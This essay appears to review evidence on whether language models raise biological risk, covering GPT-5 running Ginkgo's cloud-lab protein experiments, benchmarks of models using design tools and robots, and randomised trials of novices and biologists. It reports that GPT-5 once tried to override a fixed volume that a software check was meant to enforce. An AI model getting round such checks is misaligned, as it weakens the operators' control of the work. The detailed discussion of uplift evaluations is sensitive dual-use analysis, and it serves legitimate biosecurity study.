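The other demonstration had a harmless purpose. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that they had connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. They wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell machinery and other ingredients instead of in living cells. Researchers use it to test new proteins quickly, and some companies use it to make medicines. The companies used a test protein that glows, so a machine could easily measure how much each mixture produced.

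GPT-5 proposed a batch of recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and software sent the results back to the model. It then analysed the results, wrote notes and proposed the next batch. For the first round, it had no examples or earlier results and relied on its training. There were six rounds over six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 recipes across those rounds. The scientific paper by Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports 29,527 in the six rounds and 36,000 in the whole project.

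The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The $698 figure came from another team's published work rather than a new test in Ginkgo's laboratory, although Smith and colleagues used the same prices for the main ingredients. The 40% reduction applies to reactions in small tubes, not in the plates that the robots used to screen recipes. The cheapest recipe made about ten times as much protein per litre in a tube as in a plate, so a result from one may not hold in the other.

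People did more of the work than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote every set of instructions for the robots, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. In the first round, identical mixtures often gave very different results. GPT-5 noted the problem, and to address it, staff changed some ingredients and checked by hand how well the machines dispensed them. The model later requested additional ingredients, and staff bought those that were commercially available.

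Between the third and fourth rounds, staff also improved the DNA and cell extract used in every mixture. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, more detailed data and the paper describing the previous record. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but with so many changes, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model. OpenAI's summary of this stage mentions the model's new tools and reading material but not the better DNA and extract, though its list of limitations says people were needed to improve the protocol.

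Smith and colleagues believe that work this large and fast would have been impossible without a model-driven laboratory. That may be true, but they report no run in which scientists or ordinary optimisation software chose the recipes for the same robots. Earlier researchers had applied other kinds of machine learning to the same problem. Testing almost 30,000 sensible recipes might turn up a good one even if a much simpler program chose them. The experiment therefore shows what the model and laboratory achieved together, but not how much the model added.

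Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 contributed more than persistence. Before it received the paper on the previous record, it had suggested several ingredients that turned out to be important in that paper. However, the problem was narrow. When the team tried one of its recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that it has not yet shown that the results apply to other proteins and other versions of the process.

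### The checks between the model and the robots

Software checked each of GPT-5's designs before the robots could run it. Each design had to use the right layout, include controls and repeated samples, and stay within the permitted amounts of the available ingredients. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail.

Two of the 480 plates that the robots ran in the six rounds had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 had tried to override a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, and the team tightened the check afterwards. In the other, it had converted units incorrectly, so the mixtures lacked most of what they needed and produced no protein. That is a failure rate of about 0.4%, but all 480 designs had already passed the software check, so the model's own error rate, which Smith and colleagues don't give, must have been higher.

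In the first three rounds, a second language model also reviewed and scored the designs. The team could not establish that the scores identified better experiments, since some of the best recipes came from low-scoring designs. Costs also kept falling in the next two rounds, when nobody scored the designs.

These checks covered whether an experiment was well designed and whether the robots could carry it out, but did not screen for misuse. This was reasonable for a project whose staff chose the task and the ingredients to stock. However, a harmful experiment can be well designed, so a laboratory that accepts orders from outside customers would also have to consider who the customer is and what the experiment is for. A format check can't establish either.

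### Whether the laboratory result implies a biosecurity risk

I-XRAY exposed a harm directly, because the students obtained strangers' private details. The demonstration established that such a system could find someone's home, but not how often people would use it for stalking. Nothing harmful happened in the laboratory, so any danger has to be inferred from a cheaper way of making a glowing protein. OpenAI makes this inference cautiously, writing that the results "may have implications for biosecurity", which it assesses under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models.

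The inference is worth taking seriously because proposing experiments, running them and learning from the results is useful throughout biology. The robots also did physical work that usually requires trained people, which is relevant to the expertise barrier that SIPRI's researchers emphasised in 2019. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models may need less help. Smith and colleagues expect similar projects to become common.

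The project still required expertise. Much of the tacit knowledge came from Ginkgo's staff, who built it into the robots' instructions and used it again when something went wrong. The paper has more than fifty authors, most of them at Ginkgo, whereas two students built I-XRAY from products they could buy or use online. A malicious customer of a cloud laboratory would need either staff who helped without realising what the work was for or a laboratory automated enough to need little help. The project tested neither situation.

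The task was also unusually well suited to automation. GPT-5 had a clear goal, a fixed list of ingredients and a quick numerical measure of success, and it could fail thousands of times without much consequence. A harmful project might include steps that have no such measure or that a cloud laboratory doesn't offer. If one of those steps is holding the project back, making another step cheaper changes little. For example, a 40% saving on a step that accounts for a tenth of a project's cost reduces the total by only 4%, and it makes success more likely only if money was the obstacle.

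The experiment is therefore a good reason to test whether models and automated laboratories together help people who lack training, but it can't be used to estimate how much the risk has increased. The test could use a harmless task and the four conditions described earlier, in which people have the model, the automated laboratory, both or neither. It would need to record failures as well as successes. It would also need to record how much laboratory staff helped participants, because if experienced staff corrected every mistake, the test would mostly measure their skill.

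## Tests of models connected to tools

Researchers have begun to test models together with tools, usually with the model doing the work instead of a person. Asking a model questions mainly measures what it knows, but a model connected to tools can also act, see the result and try again. For example, it can run a program, read the error message and correct the mistake. The score therefore depends on both the model and the tool, so changing the tool can change the score even if the model stays the same.

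A model's later attempts at a task can matter more than its first. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, describes tests in which several language models controlled robots, most of them simulated. On two simple tasks, older and newer models did about equally well at first, with one exception, but the newer ones improved much more on later attempts. A test that accepted only the first attempt would have missed most of this progress.

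Another simulated robot test measured the effect of removing feedback. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% when the model no longer received feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, and the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. Without a record of its earlier steps, the model placed a block correctly in two of four layouts instead of all four, and in both failures it kept repeating the same movement. The samples are small, but they suggest that a model's score depends heavily on the information it receives between attempts.

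### The four conditions

The interaction formula given earlier uses scores for the model alone, the tool alone, both together, and neither. Subtracting the model-only score from the combined score shows how much the tool adds for someone who already has the model, and subtracting the tool-only score from the combined score shows how much the model adds for someone who already has the tool.

"Tool alone" is hard to define because some tools need an operator. A trained robot controller can run by itself, but a biological design tool needs someone to choose the inputs and interpret the output. If that person is an expert, the comparison shows whether the model can replace expertise. If the person is a novice, it shows how much the model helps novices. Testers could also have a simple program operate the tool, which would show whether the job needs a language model at all. They have to make a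 similar choice for "neither", which could mean random guessing or a person with an ordinary web browser.

One of Berman and colleagues' experiments nearly covers all four conditions. It used a simulated robot arm and a policy, a separate neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. On 40 kitchen-style tasks familiar to the policy, the language models alone succeeded at most 5.5% of the time. They did far better with the policy, but every pair did worse than the policy alone. An arm with neither component doesn't move, so its score is zero and the interaction effect is negative. Testers who compared the pair only with the model alone would have seen a large increase and could have wrongly attributed it to the combination.

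The results differed on three new tasks that the policy never completed by itself. Some pairs sometimes succeeded, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant share. On the familiar tasks, the same model had done worse than two older ones because it overrode the policy too often. Whether a model improves a tool can therefore depend on whether the tool already works well, although three tasks are too few to establish how often this happens.

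Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do as part of a robot. That is clearly true for someone who has only the model, but adding one of these models would have worsened the robot's performance for someone who already had a good robot control policy and wanted it to do a familiar task.

### Models that use protein design tools

Biology has fewer complete comparisons. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether models could use biological design tools in a dual-use protein project. They divided the project into one planning task and eight others, which covered finding information, developing a strategy, choosing tools, running them and interpreting the results. Each model attempted each task ten times and received a score from 0 to 1.

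Seven of the 15 models refused every task, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. A refusal reflects a safeguard and doesn't show whether the model could have done the work, so the scores describe only the other eight. The two best were Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025. Both scored perfectly on every run of four tasks, which mostly involved finding information and choosing tools. They averaged only 0.20 and 0.30, respectively, on developing a design strategy.

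Eleven specialists did three of the tasks with the same tools but no AI. They averaged 0.55 on planning, where the two best models both scored 0.88, and 0.70 on interpreting results, where the models scored 0.90 and 0.92. At running a design tool, the specialists matched Claude Sonnet 4, with both scoring 0.86, and beat Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.76. The planning score measured how complete a plan was, which may favour a model that can write a long answer quickly over a person with an hour.

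Of the four conditions, Cai and colleagues tested models with tools and, for three tasks, expert operators with tools. They can conclude that a model can match an expert on some steps. They didn't test any model without tools, so they can't say how much the tools added. They also can't say how much a model would help a novice. They recommend that later studies compare people with and without models.

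Cai and colleagues say a model achieves "workflow success" if it gets at least one perfect score on each of the eight tasks after planning. Only Gemini 3 Pro did so, though the term overstates how reliable it was. Cai and colleagues also suggest estimating the chance of completing the whole project by multiplying the success rates for each task. Gemini 3 Pro always succeeded at four tasks, and multiplying its rates on the other four (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6) gives an estimated chance of 2.7%.

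Even that figure depends on how the test worked. The team installed the tools in advance and gave the model correct answers from earlier steps where it needed them, so a real attempt would have more ways to fail. However, the model could submit only one answer per run. A user who recognised a wrong answer could ask again, but recognising one may take expertise the user lacks.

### How much the tools add

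Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRYLAB-BENCH*, measured the contribution of tools more directly. They gave 15 models 30 scenarios in eight categories of biological risk and asked for small changes to proteins. Software then looked up each proposal among 187,695 measurements from earlier laboratory experiments, which the models could not see. If R is the measured effect in the harmful direction, the score for one proposal is

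z = (R − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average for all the changes measured in that experiment and σ is their standard deviation. A score of 0 means an average change, and 1 means one standard deviation more harmful than average. The software limited scores to between −3 and 3, then averaged each model's top three proposals, giving more weight to those in which the model had expressed more confidence. For about one proposal in six, no measurement existed and the team used an estimate.

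Each model first answered without tool results, then consulted up to six tools and revised its answer for up to four rounds. The average score rose from 0.359 to 0.475, and it rose for 13 of the 15 models. The share of proposals in the most harmful tenth of measured changes rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. Random choices would put 10% of proposals there, so most of the excess over chance was present before the models used tools.

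Claude Fable 5 has too much influence on the average because it refused 87 of 90 requests, yet its three answers count as much as another model's full set. Without it, the average rise would be about 0.09 instead of 0.116. If refusals count as zero, every model has a full set of results and the average rises from 0.249 to 0.317.

The team tested the model alone and the model with tools, and took the score for random choice, about 0, as the baseline for having neither. They also tried to separate the effect of tools from the effect of extra attempts by letting models revise their answers without tools. This raised the average score by only 0.012, which would mean that tools account for most of the increase. But the changes for individual models ranged from −1.19 to +0.61, so the team treats this comparison only as a rough check.

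Wang and colleagues did not test the tools without a language model. They considered using a simple program to rank all the measured changes but rejected it, because ranking a ready-made list is easier than proposing a change. That is a fair reason if the aim is to compare models. But if a simple program did as well as the model and tools together, restricting the model would achieve little, and regulators would need to pay more attention to the tools. Wang and colleagues say their results don't separate the risk due to the tool from the risk due to the model.

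The effect also depended on whether the tools suited the task. In one scenario the tools measured the wrong properties, and two models' scores fell by about 0.2, although most models still improved. Models with low initial scores tended to gain the most, which the team interprets as a sign that the tools limit how high scores can go. Chance may explain part of this pattern, since a model that was unlucky the first time will usually do better the next time.

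### Models that write laboratory software

SecureBio staff also led *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on laboratory tasks that depend on writing software, including DNA design and programming a laboratory robot. Biologists spent 175 hours on the same tasks without AI. Every model beat the median expert on every task for which it had a score. On the robot task, the models' averages ranged from 0.51 to 1.00, compared with 0.20 for the experts. On DNA design, they ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, compared with 0.33.

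The models did best when published methods were available and did worse when the task needed new reasoning. This fits the results in ABLE, where models were good at finding information but poor at developing a strategy.

The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds because the biologists had to answer by writing code. They had at least two years of programming experience, but for some of the work they would normally have used a dedicated design program or done it by hand. Some made coding errors, and nobody gave them feedback between tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experts might have done better with their usual tools. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models can write programs for biology than that they understand biology better than experts do.

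As in ABLE, the team tested the models with tools and had experts do the tasks without AI, but did not test the models without tools. The models' scores show what they could do with the software they had, and the experts' scores show how hard the tasks were for people who had to write code. Neither set of scores shows how much the software contributed.

### Simulated and physical robots

Outside biology, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested language models on ten low-risk tasks from housework and light industrial work. The models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

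OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Success varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. In a job that combined several of these tasks, the worst one would limit how often a model succeeded overall.

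Artificial Analysis tested the language models only in combination with a robot. Every model had the same robot and tasks, so the scores can show which model controlled the robot best, but not whether a language model did better than ordinary robot software or a person with a remote control. The table lists the conditions in each test.

| Test | Neither | Model alone | Tool alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
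| Cai and colleagues, protein design | Not run | Not run | Expert operators, three tasks | Run |
| Wang and colleagues, protein changes | Random choice, by calculation | Run | Not run | Run |
| Liu and colleagues, laboratory software | Not run | Not run | Experts writing code | Run |
| Berman and colleagues, robot arm | Zero, since the arm doesn't move | Run | Run | Run |
| Artificial Analysis, humanoid | Not run | Not run | Not run | Run |

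Simulation leaves out much of what makes physical work difficult. In some of their simulated tests, Berman and colleagues paused the world while the model decided what to do. They estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced fewer than one. A simulated robot can also fail without breaking anything. When the team let models steer a real four-legged robot, it caught a leg in a small rubbish bin and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. In another run, a model mistook a reflection in a glass door for its target, and the team had to stop the robot from charging into the glass.

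Tests on physical robots avoid these omissions but need more equipment. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a test in which the robotics company XDOF gave models two-armed robots and 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time. The tasks and robots were different from those of Artificial Analysis, so the gap between 61% and 41.2% doesn't measure how much a model's success rate drops when it moves from simulation to physical robots.

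A simulation can also underestimate a model. Liu and colleagues used an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, to program a real laboratory robot for a routine procedure with harmless material. A human assistant tried each program and sent any error messages back to the model. All three experiments worked, a better result than the model had achieved in simulation. The researchers think this was because the model didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas the assistant kept returning errors until the program ran. The assistant gave no biological advice but did provide the checking that the model had neglected, so the model might have scored lower without this help.

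### What the authors withhold

Robotics researchers can publish their tasks and show videos of the attempts, but a complete description of a biology test could help someone carry out the work it tests. Cai and colleagues withheld the pathogen's name, the properties the models had to change and the scoring details. Wang and colleagues plan to release their code and results, but will share the prompts and answers for the most dangerous scenarios only with verified researchers and AI developers. Liu and colleagues left out one prompt.

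Safety concerns also limited what the teams measured. Cai and colleagues didn't make any of the proteins the models designed. Wang and colleagues considered only single changes that other laboratories had already measured, because testing more complex changes could create the hazard they wanted to assess. These decisions were sensible, but they mean neither score can show whether a design would work in a living organism.

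Withholding details makes the results harder to check. Outsiders can't tell whether ABLE's tasks resemble a realistic project, whether its expected answers are correct, or whether another scoring rule would change the ranking of models. They also can't run the same test on a newer model. Major AI companies already use ABC-Bench before releasing models, but a company's test of its own product doesn't replace an independent one. Giving a second team limited access is a reasonable compromise, because it could repeat the test privately and publish only its scores and any disagreements.

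Keeping a test secret does help measurement, because text from a published test can end up in the data developers use to train later models, which can raise their scores without making them more capable. Cai and colleagues recommend harmless substitutes for hazardous tasks where possible. Anyone could check a substitute, but somebody would still have to show that its scores predict performance on the hazardous task.

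### Tools that nobody tested

A test also covers only the tools its designers chose, and users can add others after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI robotics employee connected it to a cheap robot arm the following week and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Painting is harmless, but other users can make such connections too. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, argues that people can make any digital tool accessible to AI agents and may soon be able to do the same with any robot or internet-connected device.

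It is also hard to guess which tools will matter. Berman and colleagues gave models a movable pointer that reported which object it was on and how far away the object was. With this simple addition, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten robot-arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects made little difference, although they also seemed likely to help.

Results can go out of date within months. On XDOF's test, GPT-6 Astra scored 19.6%, and its successor scored 41.2% two months later. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three months. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has an interest in frequent testing, but Cai and colleagues also expect tests of specific biological tools to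 become outdated quickly.

The objection therefore defeats any claim that a model is safe with every tool, but not a narrower claim about named tools on a given date. As with demonstrations, success is stronger evidence than failure, because a model that scores low might score higher with an untested tool.

Test results can stay useful for longer if testers measure skills that apply to many tools, such as finding a suitable tool or noticing when its output is wrong. In ABLE, most of the models that answered were good at choosing design tools, so a model may still find a tool that a test leaves out. Berman and colleagues' new tasks tested whether models notice wrong output, because the policy kept proposing movements that didn't work. Several newer models followed the policy's advice less often on these tasks than on familiar ones, even when they couldn't correct its mistakes.

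The four conditions also reduce the work of retesting. With five models and five tools, testing every pair takes 36 conditions: one with neither, five with a model alone, five with a tool alone and 25 with both. A sixth tool adds only six, because testers run it alone and with each model, and can reuse the other results if the models and tasks haven't changed. Even physical tests can be quick enough for this. With six robot workstations, XDOF can run all 480 attempts for one model in a day.

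## Controlled trials of people using models

A model that can operate its own tools may still be little help to a person. The person has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers, and carry out correct advice. A randomised controlled trial tests all of this together. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give only one group the model, and compare the results.

People who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or determined than those who don't, and might have succeeded without it. The students who built I-XRAY had built other devices before, so their success is weak evidence of what the same products would do for someone else. Randomly assigning people to work with or without a model makes the two groups similar on average, even in traits that nobody measured. If both groups also use the same laboratory during the same weeks, neither the equipment nor the date can explain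 a difference in their results. Chance still could, especially in a small trial, but statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance would produce. A randomised trial therefore gives the strongest evidence about what a model adds for a person with particular equipment.

Random assignment protects against differences in skill and motivation only when researchers compare the full groups as first assigned. If they leave out people who quit, or compare heavy users of the model with light users, those differences can return.

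### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it in Massachusetts in summer 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

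The organisers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, and the organisers blocked AI tools on the internet-only group's devices.

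Participants worked on five tasks that used low-risk material to model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods. They chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

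The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The table combines this result with the rates for single tasks in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
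| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row represents four people with models and five without, so different results for one or two people could have reversed the order. None of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and model users also succeeded at that task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of model users and 63% of the others succeeded at growing cells, a statistically significant difference. However, that comparison leaves out people who quit, so it loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

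Models had a more consistent effect on partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the model group than in the control group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

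Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results in a model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 times as likely to complete all three core tasks (interval 0.69 to 2.35). They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

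### What the result excludes

The interval for a typical task includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial did not establish that models helped. It also includes 2, which would mean models doubled the success rate, so the trial is not proof that they made no difference. An increase of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely.

When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that models would raise completion of the core tasks from 18.8% to 40.4%, an increase of 2.15 times or 21.6 percentage points. The results don't exclude a 2.15-fold increase, but they do exclude a 21.6-point one, since a standard calculation from the nine successes gives a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7 points. The two measures lead to different conclusions because the tasks were much harder than the team expected. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices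 to finish this work in eight weeks, but weak evidence about whether they doubled a small share.

A larger trial could narrow the range. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in that trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 7% to 14%.

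Active Site explains the low completion rate by saying that the chance of finishing all three core tasks is the product of the chances of finishing each. This would be true if success at one task were unrelated to success at another, but the results suggest they were related. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus, so if producing a virus and assembling DNA were unrelated, multiplying the success rates for those two tasks would give the share expected to finish all three, about 2% of the internet-only group and 3% of the model group. The actual shares were about three times as high in the internet-only group and nearly twice as high in the model group, so some participants were probably good at all three tasks.

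An average can hide a large benefit for a few people like these. The team found no clear differences by reasoning ability, earlier biology experience or earlier use of language models, but it could check this only for the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks.

### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

The first trials of written work used older models and found little effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage over the internet. It also cites an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without a model.

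In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with newer models. Novices answered difficult biology questions or did programming tasks from eight sets, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, so the comparison doesn't show that the novices had become experts.

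The trial was only partly randomised. Each of the 47 people who did the programming tasks was randomly assigned to one condition. Another ten people alternated between working with and without models, which controls for differences in ability but means that much of the evidence comes from a very small group. Participants also knew which condition they were in, and may have tried harder when they had the models. These weaknesses make the exact figure less certain, but they would have to be severe to account for a fourfold difference.

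Both trials used models from mid-2025, so newer models can't explain why Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect. The difference more likely comes from the tasks and how people worked on them.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless material. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model had no effect, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time. Experts helped people who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices could do alone.

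Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on describing how a model helps instead of seeking statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. Their own observations support the use of description, since a success rate alone would not reveal that an earlier version of ChatGPT with video kept giving volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. But numbers are still needed, because observers in the large trial who saw model users advance further through the steps could easily have assumed that more of them would finish.

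### Why models helped less in the laboratory

The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge. A novice may understand a written instruction but not know what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample free of contamination. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show what a movement looks like. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that working scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

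Tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain these results. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the team had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Models seemed to help most with this task and least with assembling DNA, which begins with planning on a computer.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and RAND, draws on the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people as having chosen the right materials for assembling DNA, but many of them had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on work may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29) instead of 21% (12 out of 56).

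The 41% may be too high for the rest of the group, because people who planned well may also have been more skilled at the manual work. The wrong advice helps explain why having a model was no advantage, but not why the task was hard, since people without models did about equally well. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift, which is plausible for the planning but unproven for the work as a whole.

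Participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although a model might have spotted a problem in one. In the computer-based study, models alone often did better than novices with models, so people were ignoring some good answers or making them worse. Participants in that study started from a question that an expert had written, but those in the laboratory had to work out what to ask, often without knowing the technical terms or recognising when an answer was incomplete.

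People who used the models heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, although more practice might help. Participants were not randomly assigned to heavy or light use, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. Over the trial, model users became less convinced that models were helping them, while the internet-only group became more convinced that models would have helped.

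Bottlenecks probably also made the models look less helpful than they were, since model users got further through the steps but most still failed to finish the harder tasks. That progress matters because someone who reaches the last step might succeed with a few more weeks or a little expert advice.

### Trials with trained biologists

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Developers have tested people with more training than that, but on written plans instead of laboratory work.

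In April 2026, Anthropic reported two such trials in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. In the first trial, biologists with doctoral-level training had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a demanding virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Plans by the 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Five plans that the model wrote on its own averaged 4.0.

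Nobody produced a complete plan. A fall in the average from 6.6 critical failures to 4.3 is a real improvement in the writing, but a person who followed either plan exactly would still fail. The improvement increases the danger only if the person can find and correct the remaining mistakes, which is more likely for an expert than for a novice. Some differences in the average are also hard to attribute to the models. People using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, better than those using Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

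In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop plans for a catastrophic event. Expert graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noted that the model sometimes elaborated on an unworkable idea instead of challenging it.

Later models have saved experts more time without solving this problem. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes expert teams working on two research scenarios with 16 participants each. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. They may be right, but this is their opinion about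 something a control group would measure. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably did not cross Anthropic's next danger threshold, but doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

None of these trials put trained biologists in a laboratory. Anthropic acknowledges that even a perfect written plan would leave a large gap between planning and doing. Experts already have much of the tacit knowledge that novices lack, so a better plan might help them more, but the novice trial can't show whether it does.

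### What the trials held fixed

Everyone in the Active Site trial had a laboratory, so the comparison measures what a model adds for a novice who already has one. Because nobody worked without a laboratory, the trial can't measure what the laboratory adds or estimate an interaction effect. Hong and colleagues also left out buying materials and setting up the equipment, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. A real project would require all of this work, and a model might help with some of it.

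Other conditions may have made the participants more or less successful than people outside a trial. They could not study at home, ask a friend or post a question online, and a person with months to work and an experienced friend might do much better. But they also received hourly pay and used models without the usual classifiers, and a person whose model refused to answer might do worse.

People also did the manual work themselves, whereas robots did most of it in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the effect of models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. How much automation would change the result depends on what limited people's performance. Robots could make up for a lack of manual skill, but they would still carry out a bad plan.

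The reanalysis of the DNA task gives a rough idea of the difference. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, 29 had a workable plan and 12 (16%) succeeded. If a machine did the handwork perfectly but the plans stayed the same, 29 people (38%) would succeed. If instead everyone who requested materials had a workable plan but the success rate for the handwork stayed at 41% (12 of 29), about 25 people (32%) would succeed. With both improvements, all 60 (78%) would succeed. The interaction effect would be about 24 percentage points.

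This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because it assumes perfect machines, perfect plans, and equal manual skill among people who planned well and badly. But it shows why a trial with only one of the two improvements could find a moderate gain and still poorly predict the effect of both together. The reanalysis suggests that newer models have already improved the plans. Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with automated handwork.

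### Cost, timing and possible underestimation

One of the trial's co-authors works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and has published practical lessons from the trial there. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of two leading written biology tests, $0.4 million and $2.9 million, although developers can reuse a written test on each new model. The co-author considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than the cost, since the project needed the full attention of four people for more than a year.

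Timing is a harder problem because a developer often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The essay therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps every six months, to check whether the quicker written tests are still a good guide. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use would add little expense. Comparing two models would cost much more because each would need its own large group of participants.

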